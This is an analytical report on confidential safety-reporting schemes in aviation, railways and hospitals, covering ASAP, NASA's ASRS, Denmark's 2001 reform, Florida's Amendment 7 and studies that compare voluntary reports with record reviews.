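Suppose an airliner is 800 feet above the runway and descending at 1,400 feet per minute, faster than the airline's limit of 1,000. Pilots call this an unstable approach, a term that also covers aircraft flying too fast or not yet set up for landing. The safe response is to climb away and try again. The crew instead continues and lands without damage, so the event is a near miss.

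FOQA software flags the descent within a few weeks, whether or not the crew noticed anything wrong. An analyst can see how fast the aircraft was descending each second, how much power the engines produced and when the pilots extended the flaps. The analyst may also discover that 30 other crews descended too steeply at the same airport that month, which no single crew could have known. But the data don't show why this crew descended too steeply, so the gatekeeper calls the captain, who says that a controller kept the aircraft high until late in the approach.

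The co-pilot also filed an ASAP report on the evening of the flight. She described the controller's late instruction and added something no sensor could have captured, that she had thought of calling for another attempt but hesitated to contradict a senior captain. The committee accepts her report and recommends training. If the captain has not filed a report, the committee can invite him to. If he doesn't file in time, it refers his possible violation to the FAA for investigation, so her report gives him a reason to file his own.

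The captain has a harder decision about what to put in his report. If he admits that he knew the approach broke the rules and continued anyway, the committee may call the breach deliberate and exclude the report. He could leave that out, and the flight data wouldn't contradict him, because they don't show what he knew. Even with a reading for every second of the flight, the airline depends on him to volunteer the fact that puts him most at risk.

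Pilots have little to gain from hiding a steep descent, since FOQA will probably reveal it and the gatekeeper limits the consequences for them, but they have less reason to be candid about why it happened.

### Four airlines lose their programmes

Between 2006 and 2008, ASAP programmes for pilots ended at four US airlines. The airline, the union and the FAA all had to agree to renew each programme every two years, so any one of them could end it. The dates in the table come from *Rebuilding ASAP* (AeroSafety World, 2009) and an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009).

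| Airline | Pilots' programme ended | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | December 2006 | Agreement to restore it in January 2009 |
| American | Late 2008 | Restoration under way by May 2009 |
| US Airways | Late 2008 | Restored by May 2009 |
| Comair | Late 2008 | Still suspended in February 2009 |

The airlines and unions all said they supported ASAP, but they disagreed about when an airline could penalise a pilot who had admitted a mistake. NBC DFW reported that the union at American accused the airline of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses and wanted stronger job protection for pilots who reported errors. The auditors found a related dispute over whether an airline could discipline pilots for a reported event if the airline had learned of it from another source. Many pilots also regarded extra simulator training or a test flight with an instructor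 as punishment, even though the committee meant it as a remedy.

The pilots' union at US Airways withdrew from ASAP even though its spokesman told the aviation blog Cranky Flier, in *US Airways Pilots End ASAP Participation*, that no pilot had been disciplined for anything in an ASAP report. The company did not want to change the programme either, but the union said the two sides were at an impasse over pilots' ability to report without fear. Fear of what the airline might do was enough to end reporting through this channel. In *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026), the safety consultant Antonio Cortés describes a similar effect on individuals, who may report less if they believe a colleague suffered for reporting, even when the discipline had an unrelated cause.

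Delta restored its programme at the FAA's urging, with revised terms resembling those at Northwest, the airline it had just merged with. William Voss of the Flight Safety Foundation wanted the FAA to abolish the renewal requirement because it made a proven programme too easy to disrupt. A safety manager at American agreed that the problems probably would not have arisen without the requirement. Rory Kay of the Air Line Pilots Association preferred to keep some form of renewal, since new managers and union officials had to earn each other's trust. The FAA's 2020 guidance lets programmes continue indefinitely, with a review every two years, though any party can still withdraw at any time for any reason.

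AeroSafety World gives no count of reports before, during or after the suspensions, so it doesn't show how much safety information an airline loses when pilots stop trusting a programme. Some of the missing reports may have gone to a national scheme run by NASA, which pilots at the four airlines could still use. ASAP's confidentiality rules encourage pilots to report, but they also make it hard for outsiders to learn whether pilots do. The rules kept the federal auditors from examining the airlines' ASAP data, and the FAA had no national compilation to give them.

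The auditors thought ASAP sometimes gave too much protection. In January 2006 a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots filed an ASAP report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it. An FAA inspector complained, believing that intentional disregard for safety had contributed to the death. The FAA's representative on the committee had once flown for the airline, and he later gave it confidential information from the complaint.

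The auditors recommended excluding accidents, arguing that investigators would examine them anyway and a report would add nothing significant. A report probably would add little about the sequence of events, but it could add more about the reasons, which even a thorough investigation can miss. The auditors also found airlines reporting the same altitude errors and checklist problems every quarter, with the same remedies, so getting pilots to report had not been enough to fix those problems.

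### Reports as evidence after a crash

ASAP limits discipline and FAA penalties, but those limits don't determine whether a crash victim's lawyer can obtain the reports. American judges have disagreed about that, mainly because they gave different weight to the same prediction about pilots.

The crash of American Airlines flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 killed 159 people and led to more than 130 lawsuits. American refused to hand over 23 ASAP documents. Judge Marcus of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled on the dispute in *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (1997). He rejected the privilege that some courts grant to a company's internal criticism of itself, because American's pilots had also written the reports for the FAA and the union. But he then created a new, qualified privilege for ASAP material.

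Marcus accepted that pilots might hesitate to write candidly if their reports could end up in court. In that case, plaintiffs would gain little from access, because the reports they wanted would no longer exist. The passengers' lawyers offered three replies:

- Pilots would keep reporting because doing so could spare them FAA penalties. Marcus answered that pilots also reported hazards for which they faced no penalty, and that the FAA would probably never discover some violations by itself.
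- The court could seal the reports and remove pilots' names. He thought pilots would still write less openly if an opponent might use their words in a lawsuit.
- Airlines could put every warning into ASAP and so hide what they knew. He called this a legitimate concern, but expected other records to capture more serious errors.

The lawyers' third argument is the strongest, because a company's liability often depends on whether it knew of a danger and did nothing. Marcus allowed for this by letting plaintiffs overcome the privilege if they showed in detail that they needed particular documents and could not get the information elsewhere. He mentioned earlier reports of trouble navigating into Cali as an example of what they might seek, but admitted that they would find it hard to show this need without having seen the documents.

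His evidence of a chilling effect came from sworn predictions by an American Airlines manager, the head of the Flight Safety Foundation and a manager at the Air Line Pilots Association. Canadian judges later found much the same kind of evidence inadequate in cases about cockpit recordings.

Other American courts took the opposite view. In August 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 of the 50 people aboard died. According to AeroSafety World (2008), the families' lawyers wanted ASAP reports to find out whether managers had known of unsafe conditions they could have corrected. Comair argued that without a privilege ASAP would "wither and die". Judge Karl Forester rejected this argument in February 2008. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) summarises his reasons.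 He found that Congress had restricted only release to the general public, which did not include lawyers bound by a confidentiality order, and that the regulations expressly allowed courts to order disclosure. Forester wrote that if this endangered safety, Comair should ask Congress or the FAA to change the rules.

John Prater, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, told Claims Journal (2008) that the ruling could destroy the programme nationwide, and Southwest Airlines supported Comair, its competitor, in court. Forester said Comair's argument brought to mind "cymbals banging together very loudly". Comair handed over the reports in March, according to AIN (2008).

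In *Neill v. Colgan Air, Inc. et al* (2013), Judge William Skretny of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York followed Forester and ordered Colgan Air to produce its ASAP reports from 2005 onward. A Colgan flight had crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. Skretny noted that federal courts had not followed the Cali decision. Congress had protected cockpit voice recordings and had considered the risk that disclosure would discourage ASAP reports, but it had not created a privilege for the reports. Skretny took this as a reason for judges not to create one either.

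ASAP remained widespread after the Lexington ruling. At the end of 2008 nearly 170 programmes were running at more than 70 companies, and in January 2009 American opened one for more than 18,000 flight attendants. The programmes that ended in this period ended over discipline. However, one of them was Comair's, which lapsed within a year of the ruling, so the lawsuit may have contributed to the mistrust there. The number of programmes also does not show whether pilots filed fewer reports or left out awkward details, which Marcus had feared.

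Discipline falls on pilots, while the airline pays most of the cost of a lawsuit, which may explain why unions left ASAP over discipline but not over the Lexington ruling. The Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that about 98 per cent of information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. AeroSafety World gives no calculation for this figure, which does not cover lawsuits against the airline. As a compromise for lawsuits, the foundation proposed in 2008 that a court could order limited disclosure, under a confidentiality order, to a party that showed a particular need and could not otherwise get a fair trial.

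Legal protection may also matter less to pilots than what the airline does with their reports. John Goglia, a former member of the National Transportation Safety Board, told Pierobon that most reports are not truly anonymous, because people who know the operation can usually work out who wrote them. In his experience, employees stop reporting when nobody responds, however well the company protects confidentiality. This is one expert's judgement, but any study of a chilling effect would have to rule out the possibility that reports fell because the company did not respond to them.

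### Close calls and cab cameras on the railways

American railways borrowed aviation's approach to reporting. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, began trials of the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2007. Union Pacific hosted the first at North Platte, Nebraska, and Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak later joined. Workers send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details. A team of managers, union representatives and FRA staff then looks for causes. For events the scheme covers, the railway agrees not to discipline the worker and the FRA agrees not to impose penalties.

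The largest freight railways were reluctant to make that promise. In March 2023, a month after a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, they all said they would join C3RS. Talks then stalled because the railways wanted to keep the right to discipline some workers who reported, including those who repeated the same mistake. Norfolk Southern agreed in January 2024 to a trial with about 1,000 workers at three locations. ASAP's rules might resolve the objection about repeated mistakes, because its committee can exclude such a report if the union's member agrees, but railway managers would have to share a decision they are used to making alone.

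Cameras inside locomotive cabs make discipline a more pressing issue. In 2015 Congress ordered passenger railways to install cameras facing both the track and the crew, and the FRA issued detailed rules in October 2023. The lead locomotive must keep at least the last 12 hours of images in memory built to survive a crash. The rules don't require cameras on freight trains, but large freight railways have installed many of their own.

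The 2015 law lets passenger railways use the images to investigate accidents and to check that crews obey safety laws and operating rules. It forbids using them to retaliate against an employee, but it doesn't require a union gatekeeper to control managers' access to them. If a driver uses an ordinary company channel to report passing a stop signal, the report could therefore lead a manager to video of the event. Under FOQA, an airline manager would not normally learn the pilot's name.

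Cameras could also encourage reports, if drivers expect managers to find the event anyway and C3RS protects drivers who report it. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could compare close-call reports from the same depots before and after railways installed the cameras, and check whether any change was greater where managers used the images to discipline drivers.

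## Confidential reports to a third party in the United States and Denmark

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else, and hides the reporter's name from the FAA. NASA had been taking confidential aviation reports for three decades before railway workers began sending it reports of their close calls. In Denmark, under an arrangement chosen in 2001, the regulator receives the reports itself, but the law forbids it to disclose them or use them to prosecute the people who wrote them. Both countries changed their rules on known dates, which allows some comparison of reporting before and after.

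### From TWA 514 to NASA

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA flight 514, approaching Dulles airport near Washington in poor visibility, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, and all 92 people aboard died. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to pass such warnings to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

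The FAA opened its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. Under the terms in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days, unless the case involved an accident, a crime, reckless operation, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the reports went to the FAA's own headquarters. People had to tick a box to request anonymity, which the FAA promised only as far as the law allowed.

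Pilots had reason to be wary of the FAA. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an FAA scheme for reporting near mid-air collisions that ran from 1968 to 1971 and also offered immunity. The FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme. Participants in an earlier FAA study of near collisions also believed the agency had manipulated the data or left some of it out. Most aviation organisations opposed the 1975 programme, so the FAA asked NASA to take it over. NASA has no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976.

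Reports then rose about tenfold, according to congressional testimony that Eisenbraun cites. Billings, a NASA researcher who later managed the project, counted 1,464 reports in its first quarter, although the designers had expected only about 2,000 a year. Eisenbraun took the rise as a sign that immunity mattered, but the FAA's programme had already offered nearly the same immunity, with the same five-day limit. The rise is better evidence that having an independent receiver mattered. But NASA also began to remove every reporter's identity without waiting for a request, and the pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the scheme to their members. The tenfold figure comes from people defending ASRS, and Eisenbraun does not say how many reports the FAA had received.

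### What happens to a report

The current procedure appears in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets the legal terms:

1. The reporter fills in a form, usually online. An identification strip at the top holds the person's name and contact details, and the rest holds the facts and a written account. Airlines can also forward reports that their staff have already filed internally.
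2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. In both cases the reporter's name goes with it.
3. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA may send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever can correct it. NASA cannot order anyone to act.
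4. Analysts merge reports about the same event and choose which ones deserve full analysis. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of filing. It keeps no copy, and deletes the names of people and companies from the account.
6. The finished record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

An airline's gatekeeper can look up a pilot's name for a limited period, but once NASA has returned the strip, it no longer has a name to give to a court or a regulator. The drawback is that nobody can ask the reporter a question that comes up a year later.

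Koteskey's *ASRS Reporting* describes what happened after one report. A pilot wrote that a concrete area beside a runway at Los Angeles looked like a taxiway but connected to nothing, so a crew might turn onto it by mistake and leave the runway. NASA notified the airport's manager in January 2023. The airport replied that the concrete was part of a tunnel and had to stay, and that its markings met the standards, but agreed to enlarge the yellow X painted there and move it closer to the runway. Flight data would not have revealed this hazard until a crew had turned onto the concrete.

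### What the immunity covers

In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, who directed ASRS in the 1990s, distinguishes two promises that people often confuse. *Use immunity* means that the authority will not use a report against the person who wrote it. *Transactional immunity* means that it will not punish the person for the event, even if it has other evidence. Reynard thought that a scheme might succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

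ASRS reporters get the first promise and a limited form of the second. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using ASRS reports, or anything derived from them, in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. The FAA will also impose no fine or licence suspension for a violation if:

- it was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence
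- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it

The FAA can still record that the person broke the rules, and that finding would make them ineligible for the waiver for the next five years. The waiver does not mention revoking a licence. It binds only the FAA, so it gives a pilot no defence against an employer or an injured passenger. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

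The waiver has value only if the FAA hears of the violation from someone else, since NASA will not reveal who reported it. In the model based on Kaplow and Shavell, a report was also a confession, but someone who files with ASRS faces a penalty only if the event surfaces in another way, as does someone who stays silent. With the same symbols, the expected penalty is *qP*(1 − *a*) for someone who files and *qP* for someone who stays silent, as there is no extra penalty for concealing something that nobody had to report. If *P* is 150 and *a* is 0.9, filing lowers the expected penalty by 13.5 when the chance of discovery is 0.1, and by 94.5 when it is 0.7.

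Better recording therefore gives people more reason to report under these terms, as long as they believe the promises and the waiver covers what they did. This incentive disappears after an accident, when NASA passes on the reporter's name. An engineer whose employer had started to search its interaction logs would also have more reason to report if a comparable waiver bound the employer.

### The attempt to abolish the waiver

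In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the original waiver, which still protected everyone involved in an event if anyone had reported it. He told Congress that the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. He objected that people could escape punishment even when others had seen them break the rules. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28 per cent of the halted cases had instead failed because the FAA had not checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed.

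Under a compromise that took effect in July 1979, the waiver protected only people who had filed a report themselves and could prove it, and it excluded anyone with an earlier violation. The FAA later limited that exclusion to people with a violation in the previous five years. People also got 10 days to file instead of five.

Eisenbraun worried that some people would no longer report, but the scheme grew. It had received about 17,000 reports when he wrote and more than 297,000 by the time of Reynard's account, some 19 years after it opened. Reports averaged roughly 17,000 a year after the change, compared with about 5,000 before it. Human error featured in about 70 per cent of reports in both periods, so people do not seem to have stopped describing mistakes. Some of the growth probably reflects more air traffic, and some may come from the new rule itself, because each crew member now needed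 a separate report to gain protection, as Eisenbraun had foreseen. Still, the figures show that a reporting scheme can survive a considerable cut in immunity if it keeps reporters' names secret.

### Denmark's change of law

In the 1990s, the press could request Danish pilots' reports and prosecutors could use them. Christensen (2007), who was a director at the Danish aviation authority, recounts the history in *Learning from Incidents*. In 1997 the authority had to reveal the contents of reports under the country's freedom-of-information law. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

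Reports halved within two years of a specific breach of confidence. Canada's Transportation Safety Board had no comparable figure to show the judges who doubted its warnings. Christensen gives no counts for the two years and does not rule out other causes. Disclosure to the press is also a greater threat to a reporter than disclosure to lawyers under a court order. Even so, such a large drop after the breach is difficult to dismiss as ordinary variation.

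Parliament changed the law unanimously, and the new system started in August 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) sets out three changes made together:

- Failing to report became illegal.
- The authority could no longer disclose reports, and could use them only for safety analysis.
- Nobody could be prosecuted on the basis of a report they had filed.

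SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* adds that anyone who breaches the confidentiality commits an offence.

Over the next two years, reports of the kind pilots had filed under the old system rose by more than 75 per cent. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds. About 24 per cent concerned air traffic control and described events the authority had not heard about before. Those reports belong to a new category, so they don't show whether people who could already report became more willing to do so, and the increase in pilots' reports is the fairer comparison.

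Even that increase has several possible causes. The law began threatening to punish people who stayed silent at the same time as it began protecting people who reported, and the two effects cannot be separated using the figures. The threat was probably the weaker influence for near misses that only the crew knew about, because the authority would seldom learn of a missing report. New forms and publicity may have helped at first, but they are less likely to explain why the total then held at about 3,700 a year until early 2007.

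Denmark does not give the year from which it measured the 75 per cent rise. If reports that year were still at their 1998 level, half that of 1996, the rise would have brought them to only about 88 per cent of the 1996 figure. The reform may therefore mostly have undone the damage of 1997, rather than made people more willing to report than they were before.

The Danish case also suggests that a reporting scheme can work without an independent receiver. Danish pilots' reports went to the regulator, an arrangement American pilots had rejected in 1975. A statute backed the promise to Danish pilots, whereas the promise to American pilots rested on a circular from an agency that had withdrawn an earlier promise of immunity.

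### The European rule

The European Union soon adopted a similar combination in Directive 2003/42/EC, which called for compulsory, confidential and non-punitive reporting. Denmark implemented the directive in 2005. Regulation 376/2014 replaced it and has applied since November 2015. This is the aviation rule that Pustozerova and colleagues suggested as a pattern for AI.

The regulation requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain others to report listed types of event within 72 hours. Organisations and national authorities must also accept voluntary reports about anything else that people consider a hazard. If an organisation finds a safety risk in a report, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days.

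Member states may not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches that they know about only because someone reported them, although national criminal law can override this. Employers may not penalise staff for what they reported. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk that amounts to a profound failure of professional responsibility.

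Because of the word "only", the European rule no longer prevents proceedings if a regulator learns of a mistake from radar data as well as from the pilot, whereas the American waiver still prevents a fine or suspension. The European protection therefore covers fewer events as recording improves, and the same is true of ASAP's limits on discipline.

### Which features bring in reports

Protection from punishment has the most evidence behind it, mostly from cases where people lost that protection, including the FAA's near-collision scheme and a prosecution in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam abandoned a take-off when they saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Julian Moxon reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic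 organisation, blamed the case for a 50 per cent fall in reporting. Flight International later cited a similar claim by the Dutch air traffic agency. Eurocontrol and the agency both wanted more protection for controllers, but the agency could count its own reports.

A promise of protection can be useful even if it excludes serious misconduct. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the psychologist James Reason wrote that aviation organisations judged only about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. If that is roughly right, a just culture policy that excludes culpable actions can still protect most people who have something to report.

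Ease of filing has clearly affected the number of reports that reach NASA. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* estimated that ASRS would receive up to 126,000 reports a year. Airlines would forward 107,100 of them electronically, individuals would file 18,660 online, and 240 would arrive on paper. A pilot whose airline forwards ASAP reports does not have to spend another half-hour writing a separate report for NASA. But these figures partly reflect how many airlines have connected their software. They also mean that about 85 per cent of reports pass through an employer's system first, so NASA's independence cannot be the main reason people write them.

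Experts consider feedback very important, but none of them compares the number of reports before and after it was introduced. Reynard believed that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. In his time, NASA replied to each report within days, enclosing the stamped strip, a thank-you letter, the latest safety newsletter and two blank forms. Pierobon's interviewees agreed that feedback matters. Cortés warned that a company that invites reports before it can process them will quickly lose its employees' trust, and Goglia praised an airline that made managers respond to a concern by the end of the shift. At the charter airline Avion Express, which tells reporters what action it took, 70 to 75 per cent of reports are voluntary. Its head of safety sees this as a sign of trust, but she gave no earlier figure for comparison.

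A company could easily test the effect of feedback by giving detailed replies to reports in some departments before others, then comparing how many reports each group makes afterwards. The effect of punishment would be harder to test, because people in every department would hear about the first dismissal.

### What report counts leave out

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA says it now generally gets over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots. These counts don't measure how often things go wrong in the air. Annual reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and rose back to 106,087 in 2023. The 2020 drop therefore doesn't show that flying had become safer or that people had become more afraid to report.

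Dividing by the number of flights would solve only part of the problem, because people choose what to report. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* illustrates this with American railways. From 1997 to 2000, railway employees had 119 deaths and 33,738 recorded injuries, while contractors had 31 deaths and 1,466 recorded injuries. Contractors had far fewer recorded injuries per death, which may have been because their work was more dangerous or because they were more reluctant to report injuries. ASRS analysts are also not allowed to contact other people to check whether an account is true. Billings, quoted by Koteskey, thought such reports were useful for studying the narratives, not for counting events.

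Immunity can also distort what people report. Bond complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank ASRS forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Defenders of the scheme answered that only about 3 per cent of reports concerned enforcement. That figure seems to be based on 175 reports that matched FAA inquiries in a sample from 1978, compared with some 5,500 reports a year, so it leaves out everyone who filed as a precaution and never heard from the FAA. Precautionary reports may still describe real hazards, but a large number of them would make violations look more common in the database than hazards that carry no penalty.

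More reports also require more analysts. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* quotes an estimate that ASRS cost about $3 million a year when it handled around 30,000 reports. In 2025, NASA gave a similar annual cost for about four times as many reports. Computers account for part of the saving per report, but analysts now also study only selected reports in full.

It is even harder to establish whether this reporting has prevented accidents. Reynard was confident that it had saved lives, but accepted that nobody can document an accident that did not happen. Denmark's figures for private aircraft entering runways by mistake are slightly better evidence. Reports of these events rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, after the authority campaigned about the problem, and then fell to 9 by 2006. The rise probably reflects greater awareness. The fall looks more like a real improvement, because the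 total number of reports stayed fairly steady, although private pilots may have lost interest in reporting once the campaign was over.

Repairs are easier to count than prevented accidents. According to Billings, ASRS issued 130 alerts in its first quarter and received 108 replies, and in 70 cases the FAA or another recipient was taking action. Bond later said that the FAA's regional directors had learned nothing significant from ASRS that they did not already know. Even if he was right, a report can prompt an agency to fix a problem it has known about for years, such as a faulty runway marking.

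## Hospitals: legal protection, under-reporting and recorded operations

When a nurse in an American hospital explains a wrong dose, the explanation can be privileged, so the patient's lawyer may never read it. But the lawyer can obtain the electronic record of the dose, with a time stamp on every entry, through discovery. Researchers have also searched hospital patients' records for harm and then checked how much of it staff had reported. Aviation's confidentiality rules make this kind of evidence hard to collect.

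### What the 2005 Act protects

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals and other healthcare providers voluntarily send accounts of errors and near misses to *patient safety organisations*, outside bodies that analyse them. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), the final rule published in the Federal Register, explains that the Act makes this material privileged and confidential so that providers will share it without fear of liability. Reports to NASA's ASRS also go to an outside body, but its waiver covers only FAA penalties, whereas the Act mainly protects against lawsuits.

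*Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product*, a summary from the US Department of Health and Human Services, calls the protected material *patient safety work product*. After reading it in private, a judge can still release it for a criminal trial if it contains evidence of a crime that prosecutors can't reasonably get elsewhere. The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing employees for reporting in good faith.

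The Act's privilege doesn't cover medical records, bills, discharge papers or other original records, or anything a hospital collects for a different purpose. HHS's guidance *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016) adds that a hospital can't use the privilege to withhold records it has to keep for a regulator.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner. The patient's lawyer can get the medication record, the blood tests and the notes on the bleeding that followed. If the nurse then writes in a report for a patient safety organisation that two vials looked alike and that she was covering two wards, the report is privileged. The lawyer can still ask her about the vials under oath, because the underlying facts aren't privileged, but has to think to ask.

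### Florida's removal of protection

Florida moved in the other direction in November 2004, when its voters approved Amendment 7 to the state constitution, with 81.2 per cent in favour according to the Florida Supreme Court. The amendment, reprinted in a Florida Senate analysis, gives patients access to any record that a hospital makes or receives about an adverse medical incident, but the hospital must not identify the patients involved. Its definition of such incidents covers acts that "could have caused" injury, so it includes near misses.

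The amendment and the federal Act conflicted when the family of Marie Charles, a patient, sued a hospital in Jacksonville. According to the National Law Review, the hospital handed over two incident reports about her care and the reports that state law required it to compile, but withheld reports about other patients as patient safety work product. The state's Supreme Court ruled against the hospital in January 2017, according to Justia's summary, *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017). The court held that sending such reports to a patient safety organisation did not make them privileged, because Florida already required hospitals to create and keep them.

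The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected* then advised providers to review their reporting systems and perhaps restructure them. Under the Florida court's reasoning, the privilege covers less whenever a state requires hospitals to keep another kind of record. Faben, Melamed and Stoltzfus Nankerville (2024), in *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All*, contend that courts have misunderstood the Act, which they say Congress designed so that providers could assess care honestly. The uncertainty in their title matters in practice because a nurse has to decide whether to write a candid account long before a judge rules on whether it is protected.

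Judges also decide what lawyers may ask about a reporting system. In *Tallahassee Memorial v. Wiles*, which reached Florida's First District Court of Appeal, the trial judge let the plaintiffs question the hospital's representative about general policies, adverse incidents and the system for collecting confidential reports, but not about the hospital's review committees or how it analysed incidents.

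Amendment 7 took effect on the day of the vote, which made it a good opportunity to measure what happens when reporters lose protection. Barach (2005), in *The Unintended Consequences of Florida Medical Liability Legislation*, wrote that reporting had begun to decline, that some hospitals had told staff not to discuss adverse events without a lawyer present, and that some meetings about patients' deaths had stopped or switched to fictitious cases. Barach was an associate dean for patient safety in Miami and could have seen this himself, but he strongly opposed the amendment, called part of his evidence anecdotal and gave no counts. The evidence is firmer for one institution, the state's patient safety corporation, which Florida Senate staff found "in limbo" in 2008 while it waited for a favourable court ruling on the amendment or for federal certification.

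### Searching records for unreported harm

Many researchers search hospital records with the Global Trigger Tool. Nurses or pharmacists read the records of discharged patients and look for *triggers*, such as an abnormal blood test or a dose of an antidote. When they find one, they check whether medical care caused or contributed to an injury, and a doctor confirms the finding. The method counts injuries whether or not anyone made a mistake.

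In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of finding harm among 795 patients treated at three large American hospitals in October 2004. The hospitals all had well-established safety programmes.

| Method | Harms detected | Share of the 393 found |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger tool | 354 | 90.1% |
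| Automated check of discharge codes | 35 | 9.0% |
| Hospitals' voluntary reports | 4 | 1.0% |

The three counts add up to 393, so the table doesn't show how many harms were found by more than one method. At one of the hospitals, a separate team reviewed everything on file about the same patients. Of the patients this review found had been harmed, the trigger tool identified 94.9 per cent and the voluntary reports identified none.

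Two European studies checked whether each harm was in the reporting system. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues used 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported...* (2011). Reviewers had found 498 harms, and staff had reported 10 of them (2.0 per cent). Adding patients' complaints and legal claims raised the total only to 18. The harms staff reported tended to be ones the reviewers judged more preventable than those patients complained about, which is a little reassuring because hospitals can learn most from preventable harms.

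*Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a review of 20 randomly chosen records a month for four years at the university hospital in Linköping, Sweden. The reviewers found 271 harms in 960 records, of which staff had reported 17, or 6.3 per cent. Although staff seldom reported harms, they filed 24,834 reports in those years. If the sample was typical, only about 2,300 of these concerned harms that the reviewers would have counted. Many of the others were probably near misses, risks and suggestions, which the system also accepted.

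Reports and record searches also tend to pick up different events. *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital* found 16 harms in a sample of one month's intensive-care records, none of which staff had reported. The 11 reports that staff did file that month described other events, but this is weaker evidence because the reviewers had read the records of only 8 per cent of the month's patients, so most of the reports probably concerned people outside the sample.

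### The reporting ratio

The Dutch and Swedish percentages are *reporting ratios*, meaning the fraction of events found by a record search that someone had also reported. Classen and colleagues' 1 per cent is a share of all the harms that three methods detected, so it isn't strictly a reporting ratio.

The ratio helps to separate how often things go wrong from how willing people are to report them. A count of reports, such as ASRS's, combines the two. In an invented hospital, a search of sampled records finds 200 harms in the first year. The table shows three possibilities for the second year, assuming that reports of every kind rise and fall together.

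| Year | Harms found | Of these, reported | Reporting ratio | All reports filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 20 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Second year, care is safer | 100 | 10 | 10% | 500 |
| Second year, staff are afraid | 200 | 10 | 5% | 500 |
| Second year, staff are afraid and harm doubles | 400 | 20 | 5% | 1,000 |

A manager who counted only reports would see them fall to 500 whether care had improved or staff had become afraid to report. If staff had become afraid and harm had also doubled, the manager would see no change. The ratio falls only when staff report a smaller share of incidents.

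The same confusion arises with real data. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian wards for newborns, found that units with anonymous reporting had about three times the odds of belonging to the group with more errors. The survey can't show whether those units made more mistakes or admitted more of them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns in its *NPSD Chartbook* that nobody can calculate how common events are from its national database of voluntary reports.

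The ratio has weaknesses too. A search can't find a near miss that left no trace in the record. If frightened staff report less and also write less detailed notes, the search finds fewer harms and the ratio may barely change. Anonymous reports are hard to match to a patient, which makes the ratio look lower than it is. Dutch hospitals that declined to take part gave the anonymity of their reports as one reason.

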